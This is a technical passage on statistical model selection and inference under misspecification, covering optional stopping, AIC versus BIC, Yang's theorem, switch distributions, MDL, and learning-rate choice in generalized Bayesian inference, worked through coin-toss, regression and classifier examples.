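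A p-value based on the likelihood ratio respects sufficiency but violates conditionality. Suppose a result has probability 0.1 under the null hypothesis and 0.2 under the alternative in one experiment, and a result in another experiment has probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The likelihoods are proportional, but if no other result in either experiment has as high a likelihood ratio, the p-values are 0.1 and 0.2.

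The proofs cover only finite sets of results and parameter values. They don't cover the third-tail plan, which has no limit on the number of tosses, but they do cover a version with a limit and a finite list of values for θ. Evans thinks infinite sets only approximate a finite reality, so for him this is a minor restriction.

The logic is therefore no longer in doubt within this setting. It remains open whether conditionality should require identical outputs at all. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota leave that to the statistician's judgement, and mention an alternative in which conditioning improves the evidence instead of preserving it. Their theorem does not settle which reading is right, because it assumes that conditionality requires identical outputs.

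### Sampling until the result looks significant

The strongest argument for counting the plan is that experimenters can stop when they get the result they want. Mayo's example is someone who measures a quantity repeatedly until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for significance, and stops after 169 measurements. Even if the true value is zero, this person will eventually reach the threshold with probability 1. Testing after each of the first 100 measurements gives a 37% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% for a single test. A frequentist therefore treats these data differently from 169 measurements planned in advance, although the likelihoods are proportional.

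A Bayesian can reply that the p-value is at fault. Suppose half the prior probability is on exactly zero and the other half follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals that of one measurement. The data then favour zero by a Bayes factor of 1.9, whatever the stopping rule. But if a Bayesian uses a flat prior for convenience, the 95% posterior range will exclude zero every time this person stops, even if the true value is zero.

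A method that ignores the plan of the experiment cannot guarantee an exact error rate, because the error rate depends on the plan. Suppose a rule rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair after 9 heads and 3 tails, or anything more extreme. If the coin is fair, the rule is wrong 7.3% of the time when the plan is to toss 12 times, and 3.3% of the time when the plan is to toss until the third tail. A method that ignores the plan can at most guarantee an upper limit on the error rate that holds for every plan, and Bayes factors with a proper prior do this. If the coin is fair, the Bayes factor against fairness behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with a dollar and makes only fair bets, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the experimenter stops.

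That protection reduces the chance of detecting a biased coin. With a uniform prior and exactly 12 tosses, a Bayes factor of 20 requires at least 11 heads or 11 tails. A fair coin gives such a result 0.6% of the time, far below the 5% limit, but a coin with θ = 0.75 gives one only 16% of the time. Someone who commits to 12 tosses in advance can use NML's threshold of 10 heads or 10 tails, which stays within the 5% limit and detects the biased coin 39% of the time.

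## Finding the true model and predicting well are different goals

Someone choosing between the fair-coin and biased-coin models may want to know whether the coin is fair, or only to predict later tosses well. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, call these goals identification and estimation. A method for identification should be consistent, meaning that the probability of selecting the smallest true model approaches 1 as the data grow. A method for estimation should be efficient, meaning that in large samples the selected model predicts about as well as the best candidate would. Unlike consistency, efficiency does not require any candidate to be true.

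### Two penalties for extra parameters

Akaike introduced his information criterion, AIC, in 1973 to estimate how well a fitted model would predict a new sample of the same size. Suppose a model has k parameters, and θ* is its best parameter value. On the data used for fitting, the log-likelihood of the estimate θ̂ exceeds that of θ* by k/2 on average. On new data, θ̂ does worse than θ*, also by k/2 on average. For each parameter, the squared error of the estimate averages 1/(nI), and an error of that size costs ½ · nI · 1/(nI) = ½ over n new observations. The fit to the old data therefore understates the loss on new data by k, and AIC adds this back:

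AIC = −log p(data | θ̂) + k.

Akaike's own formula doubles both terms, which does not change the ranking of models. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (1.44 bits). The derivation assumes the model is at least nearly true. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, mention an extension that drops this assumption, but analysts rarely use it because it is hard to compute.

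The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, approximates the code length that corresponds to the marginal likelihood. The likelihood's peak narrows in proportion to 1/√n in the direction of each parameter, which adds ½ log n per parameter to that code length. BIC keeps only this part of the Bayesian code's regret:

BIC = −log p(data | θ̂) + (k/2) log n.

BIC omits terms that do not grow with n, so it can be computed without specifying a prior. In large samples, Bayes factors and MDL usually select the same model as BIC.

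The best-fitting biased coin encodes the 12 tosses in 9.74 bits. AIC adds 1.44 bits, for a total of 11.18, and BIC adds ½ log₂ 12 = 1.79, for 11.53. Both totals are below the fair coin's 12 bits. The larger models discussed earlier show how rough these penalties are in such a small sample.

| Model | Free parameters | AIC (bits) | BIC (bits) | Bayesian code, uniform priors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
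| Fair coin | 0 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Same chance of heads on every toss | 1 | 11.18 | 11.53 | 11.48 |
| Chance depends on the previous toss | 3 | 11.97 | 13.02 | 11.98 |
| Chance depends on the previous two tosses | 7 | 14.95 | 17.40 | 11.49 |

BIC is within 0.05 bits of the Bayesian code length for the one-parameter model but 6 bits longer for the seven-parameter model. Two of the seven parameters describe what happens after an opening tail and after two tails in a row. Neither occurs in the sequence, but each of the two parameters still adds 1.79 bits to BIC.

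### Which criterion suits which goal

AIC's penalty is 1 nat of log-likelihood per parameter. If the smaller of two nested models is true, one unnecessary parameter raises the maximum log-likelihood by more than that about 16% of the time, however large the sample. AIC therefore keeps selecting models that are too large and is not consistent. BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, so its chance of making this mistake approaches zero. If the larger model is true, its advantage in fit grows faster than BIC's penalty, so BIC is consistent.

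Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, simulated data from a cubic curve with noise and fitted polynomials of degree one to five. With 10 observations, AIC and BIC each selected the right degree about half the time. With 1,000, BIC selected it 99% of the time and AIC 78%.

AIC has the advantage when no candidate is exactly true but larger models come ever closer to the truth. The best model for prediction then gets larger as the sample grows. AIC tracks it efficiently, whereas BIC chooses models that are too small. Ding and colleagues compared the two on time series of 500 values, using models that predict each value from up to 15 earlier ones, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Efficiency in the table is the smallest excess prediction error among the candidates divided by that of the selected model, so 1 is perfect. The third column shows their bridge criterion, whose penalty rises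 steeply with size for small models and more slowly for larger ones.

| Process that generated the data | AIC | Bridge criterion | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the last 3 values | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| No candidate is exactly true | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Depends on the last 10 values | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the true model was a candidate, but AIC predicted better than BIC because 500 values were too few to estimate ten parameters well. Having the true model on the list is therefore not enough reason to prefer BIC for prediction. Ding and colleagues recommend BIC for decisions such as which genes to study in a costly follow-up experiment, because AIC might add several genes with tiny, uncertain effects.

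Cross-validation fits each model to part of the data and scores it on the rest, and it can serve either goal. Leaving out one observation at a time gives results like AIC's in large samples. If the part used for scoring grows much faster than the part used for fitting, the results resemble BIC's.

### Yang's theorem

The bridge criterion is designed to be efficient in large samples whether or not a candidate is true. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) gets the same result by using the data to choose between AIC and BIC. Efficiency concerns one fixed truth as the sample grows. Minimax-rate optimality is a stricter standard that considers the truth that is hardest for the method at each sample size. It requires the method's worst-case error to shrink as fast as that of any possible method. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the best rate is 1/n. AIC achieves it if the number of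 candidate models of each size grows no faster than exponentially with the size.

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent method can achieve it. The theorem concerns regression with independent normal errors, and it measures error as the average squared error at the points where observations were made. It has three conditions:

1. Two of the candidate models are nested, with the functions in the smaller one forming a linear subspace of those in the larger.
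2. The larger model contains a function φ that is orthogonal to the smaller model at the observed points, and the average of φ² over those points stays between two positive constants as n grows.
3. Some function in the smaller model belongs to no candidate except those that contain the whole smaller model.

The second condition ensures that the data keep providing information about the difference between the models, and the third that a consistent method must sometimes settle on the smaller one. If all three hold and a method δ selects the true model with probability approaching 1, then

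n · sup R(f, δ, n) → ∞,

where R is the expected error and the supremum is over all functions f in the larger model. The worst-case error therefore shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

The proof treats model selection as a hypothesis test. The probability that a consistent method rejects the smaller model when it is true must approach zero as the sample size n grows, so the deviation needed for rejection, measured in standard errors, must grow without limit. If the truth deviates from the smaller model by half that amount, the method will nearly always select the smaller model anyway, and the resulting squared error will be a growing multiple of 1/n. By a classical result on most powerful tests, no consistent method can avoid this, however it uses the data.

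The same reasoning applies to a coin with probability θ of heads. Suppose someone reports θ = 0.5 if the criterion selects the fair coin, and the observed frequency of heads otherwise. The table gives the worst squared error over all values of θ, as a multiple of the error from always reporting the observed frequency.

| Tosses | AIC rejects a fair coin | BIC rejects a fair coin | Worst error with AIC | Worst error with BIC |
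|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 16% | 0.7% | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 120,000 | 16% | 0.06% | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| 12 million | 16% | 0.005% | 1.7 | 9.2 |

At 1,200 tosses, the worst case for BIC is a coin with θ of about 0.54, for which it selects the fair-coin model about half the time. If the coin is exactly fair, BIC's error on this scale is 0.07 and AIC's is 0.57. The usual 5% significance test performs poorly on both goals. It rejects a fair coin 5% of the time at any sample size, so it is not consistent, and its worst error is 2.5. *Prediction/Estimation with Simple Linear Models* (Yang, 2006) also found that the 5% test performs poorly in estimation.

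The theorem has limited force because the worst θ moves closer to 0.5 as the sample grows. For any particular biased coin, BIC eventually rejects fairness almost every time and the extra error disappears. The theorem matters more to someone who has a fixed number of tosses and suspects a small bias. Grünwald and Roos add that Yang's result also applies to averaging the models' predictions instead of selecting one model.

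### The catch-up phenomenon

An experiment with a novel shows why Bayesian predictions can be slow to improve. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) treated each character of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* as one observation and compared two Bayesian models with uniform priors. The first-order Markov model predicts each character from the one before it, and the second-order model uses the previous two. With an alphabet of 50 characters, for example, the first-order model would have 2,450 parameters and the second-order model 122,500.

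The second-order model can represent more of the structure of English, but it has far more parameters to estimate. The first-order model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters, and by then its code was about 40,000 bits shorter. After that the second-order model predicted better, by an average of 0.19 bits per character, and the two total code lengths were equal at about character 310,000.

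A Bayes factor compares total code lengths, so for those 210,000 characters it favoured the model that had become the worse predictor. Averaging the models did not help, because when the second-order model was still 20,000 bits behind, its weight in the average was about 2^(−20,000). Switching from the first-order to the second-order model after 100,000 characters would have given a total code length 40,000 bits shorter than either model's at character 310,000.

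Comparing the totals is the correct use of Bayes' theorem if one of the two models produced the whole book, and the prior over models encodes that assumption. Van Erven and colleagues call both models crude and chose them only as an illustration, but they found the same pattern with other common priors, including Jeffreys'. The delay can also occur when the larger model is true. If the truth is close enough to the smaller model, the total loss from averaging can exceed the total loss from switching at a good time by an arbitrarily large amount.

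### Switching between models

Van Erven and colleagues proposed putting a prior on the time of the switch. For two nested models with marginal likelihoods p₀ and p₁, the switch distribution is

p_sw(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ π(t) · p₀(x₁, …, x_{t−1}) · p₁(x_t, …, xₙ | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where π(t) is the prior probability of starting to use the larger model at observation t. Its code is at most −log₂ π(t) bits longer than that of someone who knew the best t in advance. With π(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), a switch at character 100,000 costs 33 bits, compared with the 40,000 bits it saves.

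The larger model is selected if the switch distribution's code is shorter than the smaller model's. Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, simplify the method by allowing switches only at observations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With their example prior, π(2^i) = 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)), the switch code for the 12 tosses takes 11.55 bits, so this criterion also selects the biased coin. The method includes a switch because a model with an unknown θ predicts badly until it has learned enough about θ, not because the coin is assumed to change partway through.

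The switch criterion is consistent, and van der Pas and Grünwald proved that its worst-case error is at most of order (log log n)/n when the models are nested exponential families. BIC's worst-case error is of order (log n)/n. At 12 million tosses, log n is 16.3 and log log n is 2.8. The switch criterion does not contradict Yang's theorem, which also holds for testing a fair coin, because log log n still grows without limit. In samples of ordinary size, the constants in front of these rates can matter more than a factor of log log n.

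An older criterion, by Edward Hannan and Barry Quinn, has the same rate and is simpler. It adds a penalty of c log log n per parameter, with c greater than 1. The switch criterion is better when the experimenter may stop at any time. If the smaller model is a single distribution, such as the fair coin, the switch criterion limits false alarms under any stopping rule, as a Bayes factor does. It also detects smaller biases than a Bayes factor does. When the smaller model has parameters of its own, the switch criterion protects much less against optional stopping.

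The 2008 paper made a bolder claim, that the switch distribution resolves the conflict between AIC and BIC. Its results concern model averaging and the total error over all sample sizes up to n, with the truth held fixed, whereas Yang's theorem allows the worst-case truth to differ at each sample size. Van Erven and colleagues suspected that this difference explains why the two results are compatible, but had no proof. The claim is reasonable for someone who predicts one observation after another and cares about the total loss, but it doesn't hold for someone who estimates once, after a fixed number of observations, because Yang's theorem rules out a full solution in that case.

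### Equal parameter counts, unequal flexibility

AIC, BIC and the Hannan–Quinn criterion measure a model's flexibility by its number of parameters. *Theory as data compression* gives an example in which this fails badly, using two theories of how people value lotteries, each with two parameters. In expected utility theory, people value each payoff x according to a curved function, (ω + x)^α, and average these values using the true probabilities. In the dual theory, they leave payoffs as they are but distort the probabilities, replacing p with exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ).

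*Theory as data compression* simulated 10,000 data sets from each theory. Each data set contained noisy values for 50 lotteries with two possible payoffs, and each method was used to identify the theory that had generated the data.

| Theory that generated the data | AIC | BIC | Five-fold cross-validation | MDL (NML) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48% | 48% | 68% | 99% |
| Dual theory | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

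AIC and BIC each penalize the two theories equally, so they select whichever fits better. In the expected utility formula, α and ω both change how strongly the curve bends, so they largely duplicate each other. In the dual theory, γ controls the shape of the distortion and δ its height, so the theory can fit many more patterns, including much of the noise in data that expected utility generated. The parametric complexities are 1.88 nats for expected utility and 5.12 for the dual theory, so MDL selects the dual theory only if it makes the data more than 25 times as probable as expected utility does.

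A model's complexity also depends on the experiment, and parameter counts don't reflect this dependence. If the lotteries have similar payoffs, changing the utility curve hardly affects the predicted values, so theories with curved utility become less complex. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives a related regression example in which one predictor overfits the data more than two do.

These simulations are strong evidence against counting parameters when models have different forms and samples are small. But they are a favourable test for MDL, because one of the two theories was exactly true each time and methods were scored on how often they identified it. The same paper reanalyses real experiments, where MDL tends to prefer simpler theories than the other methods do. Nobody knows which theory is true there, so the new rankings are not evidence that MDL is right.

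Cross-validation's selection of a false model may also not be a mistake if the goal is prediction. When expected utility is true, its overlapping parameters are hard to estimate from four-fifths of 50 lotteries, so its predictions for the remaining fifth are unstable, and the dual theory can predict better even though it is false. Selecting the dual theory would mislead someone who wanted to know how people value lotteries, but someone who needed predictions from a sample of that size might do well to use it.

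## When every candidate model is wrong

The simulated lottery data came from one of the two theories being compared, but real data usually come from a distribution that no candidate model contains. For example, no value of θ describes the coin-tossing machine that always produces heads after tails. Suppose it produces tails one time in three after heads, so 75% of its results are heads in the long run.

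### The closest distribution in the model

The maximum likelihood estimate still converges when every candidate model is wrong. With many tosses, the log-likelihood per toss approaches 0.75 log θ + 0.25 log(1 − θ), which is highest at θ = 0.75. In general, the estimate approaches the parameter value θ* with the highest average log-likelihood under the true distribution, which is also the value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior usually concentrates around the same θ*, and MDL estimates approach it too.

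The closest distribution may still be a poor one. Forecasts from a coin with θ = 0.75 have an average log loss of 0.81 bits per toss, compared with 0.69 for someone who knows how the machine works, and more tosses don't narrow the gap. The value 0.75 is exactly the long-run frequency of heads, but it is far from the chance of heads after tails. Jewson points out that the KL-closest value can also change a great deal when one outlier is removed or the tails of the model are slightly changed, because log loss has no upper limit.

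### Posterior ranges of the wrong width

The large-sample variance of the maximum likelihood estimate, 1/(nI), relied on a coincidence. When the model is right, the Fisher information is both the variance of the slope that one observation contributes to the log-likelihood and the average curvature. When the model is wrong, these are two different numbers. Call the variance of the slope S and the average curvature C, both at θ*. The earlier argument then gives

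θ̂ − θ* ≈ L′(θ*) / nC, with variance S / nC².

With several parameters, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate is C⁻¹SC⁻¹/n, where C and S are matrices. Statisticians call it the sandwich variance because S lies between two copies of C⁻¹. The posterior's variance depends only on the curvature C, and is C⁻¹/n whatever S is. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, warn that the true coverage of a 95% posterior range can therefore be arbitrarily far below 95%.

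Suppose a laboratory weighs one object many times on a scale whose errors it believes have a standard deviation of 1 gram, when the actual standard deviation is 2 grams. The average reading still approaches the true weight, but C is 1 and S is 4.

| Weighings | Posterior standard deviation | Actual standard error | Coverage of the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 67% |
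| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 67% |

More data shrink both widths in the same proportion, so the coverage doesn't change. The sandwich variance is correct because the analyst estimates S from the readings, as the average squared slope, instead of deducing it from the model. But it is the variance of an estimate of θ*, and θ* may still be the wrong thing to estimate.

A wrong model can also overstate uncertainty. After tails the machine always returns to heads, so its frequency of heads has half the variance it would have if the tosses were independent. A 95% posterior range that assumes independent tosses then contains the long-run frequency about 99% of the time.

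A Bayesian comparison can strongly favour one of two models even when both are equally wrong. Suppose the candidates are a coin with θ = 0.4 and a coin with θ = 0.6, equally probable at first, and the actual coin is fair, so both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on the second coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the logarithm of the odds moves up and down at random. After 1,200 tosses, there is a 75% chance that the odds favour one of the coins by at least 100 to 1. After 120,000 tosses, the chance is 97%. The odds are calculated correctly, but they assume that one of the two candidates produced the tosses, which is false here.

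### Classifiers that stay worse than the best

In these examples the estimate reached the closest distribution, but with infinitely many candidates it may never do so. Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved this in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* for classifiers, which are rules that predict a yes-or-no label from an input. Applying Bayes or MDL requires turning each classifier into a probability distribution, usually by assuming that it errs with the same probability on every input. Two-part MDL then adds the number of bits needed to identify the classifier to the number needed to identify which labels it gets wrong.

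In their construction, each input is an endless list of bits, and each classifier reads off one of them. Suppose the first classifier is wrong on 10% of examples and every other classifier on 20%. The others are always right on the easy 60% of examples and guess independently on the hard 40%. In a sample of 1,000, the first classifier makes about 100 mistakes, and listing them takes about 464 bits. Any other classifier has a 2^(−400) chance of guessing all 400 hard examples correctly, but there are infinitely many classifiers, so one that does typically first appears around position 2^400. Naming it takes about 420 bits, and it has no mistakes to list. MDL therefore selects it, although it is wrong on 20% of new examples. A larger sample doesn't help, because both code lengths grow in proportion to the sample.

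In this way MDL can end up with any error rate below H(μ)/2, where μ is the best available error rate and H(μ) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability μ. For μ = 10% the limit is 23%. This can happen even if the prior gives the best classifier nearly all its probability, as long as the probabilities of the others fall slowly enough that naming classifier number k takes about log₂ k bits. The failure also persists if the best classifier is drawn at random from the analyst's own prior.

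Averaging over the posterior doesn't remove the problem. Grünwald and Langford changed the construction so that the inferior classifiers sometimes all make the same mistake, which no vote among them can correct. When the best classifier has an error rate of 10%, Bayesian classification can then stay at about 15% error. They suspect that the true worst case for Bayes is as bad as the one they had shown for MDL. They also proved that Bayes's average error over all sample sizes cannot exceed H(μ), which is 47% here.

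Zhu and Srebro settled the worst case for two-part MDL. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, let the inferior classifiers err independently on every example, with probability L′. A classifier then has no mistakes in m examples with probability (1 − L′)^m, so naming a lucky one takes about −m log₂(1 − L′) bits. Listing the mistakes of the best classifier, whose error rate is L*, takes about m·H(L*) bits. MDL therefore selects an inferior classifier whenever −log₂(1 − L′) is less than H(L*), which means for any L′ below

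1 − 2^(−H(L*)).

They also proved that this is the worst MDL can do in the limit, whatever the prior and the source of data. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, H(L*) is 0.469 and the worst case is an error rate of 28%. MDL does badly in this construction because it selects a single classifier. The inferior classifiers make independent mistakes, so a majority vote among many of them would be almost perfect.

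The model is misspecified because the other input bits help predict the label even once the best classifier's answer is known, and the model assumes they don't. If that assumption were true, ordinary MDL would eventually find the best classifier, though with no guarantee about how large a sample it would need.

### A penalty that grows with the sample

Zhu and Srebro also studied the effect of multiplying the bits that name the classifier by a weight λ, where λ = 1 is ordinary MDL. For a best error rate of 10%, their formulas give the following limits.

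| Weight λ on the classifier's description | Worst-case error in the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% |
| Growing like √m | 10% |
| More than 10m | Almost 50% |

No fixed weight brings the error down to 10%, but a weight that grows without limit does if it grows more slowly than m/log m. One such weight is √m, which is about 32 with 1,000 examples. Naming the lucky classifier in the earlier example then takes about 13,000 weighted bits, while the best classifier needs fewer than 600 in total. If the weight grows as fast as the sample, the data never outweigh the prior, and the rule keeps the classifier with the shortest name.

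Grünwald and Langford found an equivalent remedy in an older rule based on Occam's razor. It minimizes the error rate on the sample plus a penalty of √((ln 1/P(c) + ln m)/2m), where P(c) is the classifier's prior probability. In the example, the best classifier has a prior of 0.1 and scores about 0.17, while the lucky one scores about 0.38. The guarantee holds for any source of independent examples, but the excess error shrinks slowly, roughly like 1/√m.

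### Half the points at the origin

Grünwald and Langford concede that a classification problem with infinitely many guessing classifiers is unlikely to arise in practice. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) looked for the same failure in ordinary regression. Each data point had a 50% chance of being exactly (0, 0). Otherwise, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was pure noise around 0. The candidate models were polynomials of degree 0 to 50 with normal errors of the same variance everywhere. The best available description was the flat line y = 0, which belongs to the simplest model, and the prior gave that model substantial probability.

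With 100 points, about half of them at the origin, the Bayesian average curve bent to follow the noise and predicted new points badly. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted to higher-degree polynomials. Maximum likelihood overfitted even more. When Grünwald and van Ommen applied the same Bayesian method only to the noisy points, where the model is correct, it worked very well.

The points at the origin lie exactly on the right line, but they halve the estimated variance of the errors. The noisy points then have twice the estimated variance, so the first few unnecessary coefficients each raise the maximum log-likelihood by about 1 nat on average, instead of the usual ½. A polynomial of degree 50 also has 51 coefficients, enough to pass through the origin and about 50 noisy points, which would leave no error at any of the 100 points.

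Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the difference between one distribution and an average of many. All the curves that the posterior favours pass close to the origin, so their averaged forecast is narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere. No single member of the model has this shape, because each has the same variance at every x. The average can therefore have a smaller log loss than the best member, an effect they call hypercompression. The forecasts in the experiment satisfy a theorem by Andrew Barron, which guarantees that Bayesian forecasts have a log loss close to the best member's or smaller, but the theorem does not cover the curve. The forecasts are good enough for someone who wants only a short code for the data, but the curve gives a misleading answer about how y depends on x.

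These experiments used finite samples and finitely many models, so they don't prove inconsistency, and putting half the points in one place is an extreme design. The effect was smaller but still present after moving those points elsewhere, giving them a little noise and choosing a different true curve. In a related setting with one large model instead of 51 nested ones, Bayes recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model. In a longer first version under the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems. In one simple case, ridge regression with a known variance, cross-validation worked with squared error but not with log loss.

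### Turning down the likelihood

Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

p_η(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ)^η p(θ).

Ordinary Bayes has a learning rate of η = 1, and with η = 0 the prior never changes. For the 12 tosses with 9 heads, a learning rate of ½ makes the data count as 4.5 heads and 1.5 tails, so the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 0.69 instead of 0.71. In two-part MDL, dividing the log-likelihood by λ is equivalent to multiplying the description length of the hypothesis by λ, so a weight of √m corresponds to a learning rate of 1/√m. In the regression experiment, a learning rate of about 0.4 was enough to make the curve nearly flat.

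An argument by Grünwald and van Ommen explains why a small enough rate works. Let f* be the true density and θ* the closest parameter value. For each θ, let r be the likelihood of an observation at θ divided by its likelihood at θ*, and define a new density

g_θ = f* · r^η.

If η is small enough, each of these has a total probability of at most 1, so together they form a legitimate model. This model contains the truth, because setting θ = θ* gives f*. Neither f* nor the likelihood at θ* depends on θ, so both cancel from the posterior. Ordinary Bayes on the imaginary model therefore gives the same posterior as Bayes with learning rate η on the real one, and the usual consistency theorems apply. Learning is slower by a factor of about 1/η, which is 2.5 when η is 0.4.

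Nobody knows in advance how small η must be. Choosing it by marginal likelihood gives a value near 1, which is too large, because hypercompression makes the marginal likelihood high there. Their method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order. For each candidate η, it calculates the expected log loss of predicting the next point with a single parameter value drawn at random from the posterior so far, and it selects the η with the smallest total. A single draw predicts well on average only if most of the posterior lies near the best member of the model. In their experiments, SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

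### Updating beliefs with a loss function

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, arrived at the same formula from a different question. Suppose the analyst has a prior over some quantity θ and a loss ℓ(θ, x) that measures how badly θ suits an observation x, but no trustworthy likelihood. They require the update to be coherent, so that processing the data in two batches gives the same result as processing them together. The new distribution q should also stay close to the prior while keeping the average loss small. This leads to minimizing

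E_q[ℓ(θ, data)] + D(q ‖ prior),

and the solution is proportional to the prior times exp(−ℓ(θ, data)). Losses from separate batches add, so their exponentials multiply and the order of the batches doesn't matter. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood, the solution is the ordinary posterior, and the smallest value of the sum is the code length that corresponds to the marginal likelihood. Jewson regards this as the clearest account of what a Bayesian analysis means when the model is known to be wrong.

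A loss has no natural scale, however. Doubling it leaves the best θ unchanged but makes the posterior narrower. A likelihood gets its scale from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, but a general loss needs a learning rate. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) therefore treats the rate as part of the analyst's preferences, and calibration as the replacement for the scale that ordinary Bayes supplies automatically. According to the paper, analysts should state whether their posterior represents beliefs or is only a rule for making decisions.

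### Competing rules for the learning rate

For one parameter in a large sample, the posterior has the sandwich variance if η = C/S. This rate is ¼ for the laboratory scale and 2 for the machine, whose posterior was too wide. With several parameters, one rate may not suit them all. For example, an analyst might fit a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance to data from a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails. The posterior for the mean has the right width, but the sampling variance of the estimated variance is 2.5 times what the model implies. The right rates are 1 for the mean and 0.4 for the variance, and using 0.4 for both makes the range for the mean 58% too wide. Jewson describes methods that reshape the log-likelihood to avoid this.

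Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other rules for choosing η. One, by Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker, makes the expected information gain equal what it would be if the closest member were true. Another, by Simon Lyddon and colleagues, matches the spread of estimates from a version of the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by reusing the observed one. The last, by Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin, adjusts coverage directly. It draws new samples from the observed data, calculates a 95% posterior range for each, and changes η until 95% of the ranges contain the original estimate.

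| Rule | Coverage with a badly wrong noise level | Coverage when the noise depends strongly on a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Well below 95% | Too low |
| Holmes and Walker | Well below 95% | Too low |
| Lyddon and colleagues | About 95% | Too low |
| Syring and Martin | About 95% | About 95% |

All four did well when the misspecification was mild. The comparison favours Syring and Martin's rule because the main test was coverage, which the rule is designed for, while SafeBayes is designed for prediction. Martin also co-wrote both the comparison and the paper on the rule.

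None of the rules helped in a medical example about how large a measured improvement must be before patients report feeling better. A logistic regression with the wrong curve put the threshold in the wrong place, and changing the learning rate does not move the centre of a large-sample posterior. Wu and Martin replaced the logistic model with a loss that counts how often a threshold disagrees with the patients' reports. Syring and Martin's rule then reached 95% coverage, while SafeBayes chose rates that were too large.

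### Findings from 2024 to 2026

In *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024), McLatchie, Fong and colleagues proved that the learning rate hardly affects forecasts once the posterior has concentrated. After 900 heads in 1,200 tosses, for example, the forecast probability of heads is 0.750 with a rate of 1 and 0.748 with a rate of ¼, though the posterior is twice as wide at the lower rate. The rate can matter in small samples. The theorem doesn't contradict the regression experiment, because there the posterior had failed to concentrate around the best member.

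With a rate of ¼, the laboratory's 95% range for the object's weight is correct, but its forecast for the next reading still assumes errors of 1 gram, so a 95% forecast range contains only 67% of readings. Raising the density of the new reading to the power ¼ as well corrects the forecast in this example, and McLatchie and colleagues mention a general proposal of this kind.

If forecasts barely depend on the learning rate η, they are a poor guide to choosing it. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examined a proposal to choose η by checking whether data simulated from the posterior resemble the real data, and found that the check cannot distinguish between learning rates in the standard normal regression model. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated regressions in which the model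 omitted a relevant variable. Some forms of cross-validation selected rates that shrank towards zero roughly like 1/n, and some selected an infinite rate in a fixed share of samples, which leaves only the maximum likelihood estimate. SafeBayes selected a constant rate. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush also proved that if the rate falls as fast as 1/√n, the posterior mean stops agreeing with the maximum likelihood estimate to within its standard error.

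Other work makes the choice of learning rate depend on the goal. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, set aside some data and use them to form a posterior for the rate. They score the held-out data jointly when the goal is to estimate θ*, and one observation at a time when the goal is to predict. Much of their work concerns discounting one data source among several. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for the rate that brings the posterior close to the sandwich variance. For an important choice of weights, this rate never exceeds the one from an established matching rule, so the resulting ranges are wider and less likely to miss the target.

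Calibration by repeated sampling is slow, and *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) speeds it up by giving the observations random weights instead of drawing new samples. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports that raising the learning rate above its calibrated value led to ranges that missed the target far too often, and lowering it led to needlessly wide ranges. The paper's alternative has no learning rate, but it covers only a particular class of models for discrete data.

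### Fixing the model instead

A critic can say that these methods work around a wrong model instead of correcting it. The laboratory needs no learning rate if it estimates the scale's standard deviation from the readings, which adds one parameter and corrects both the range for the weight and the forecasts. Anyone who plotted the regression data would notice fifty points in the same place and allow the noise there to differ. A learning rate also doesn't improve the forecasts in large samples. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of the problems, but adds that it may be harder to interpret or compute, and that even very complex models can be misspecified.

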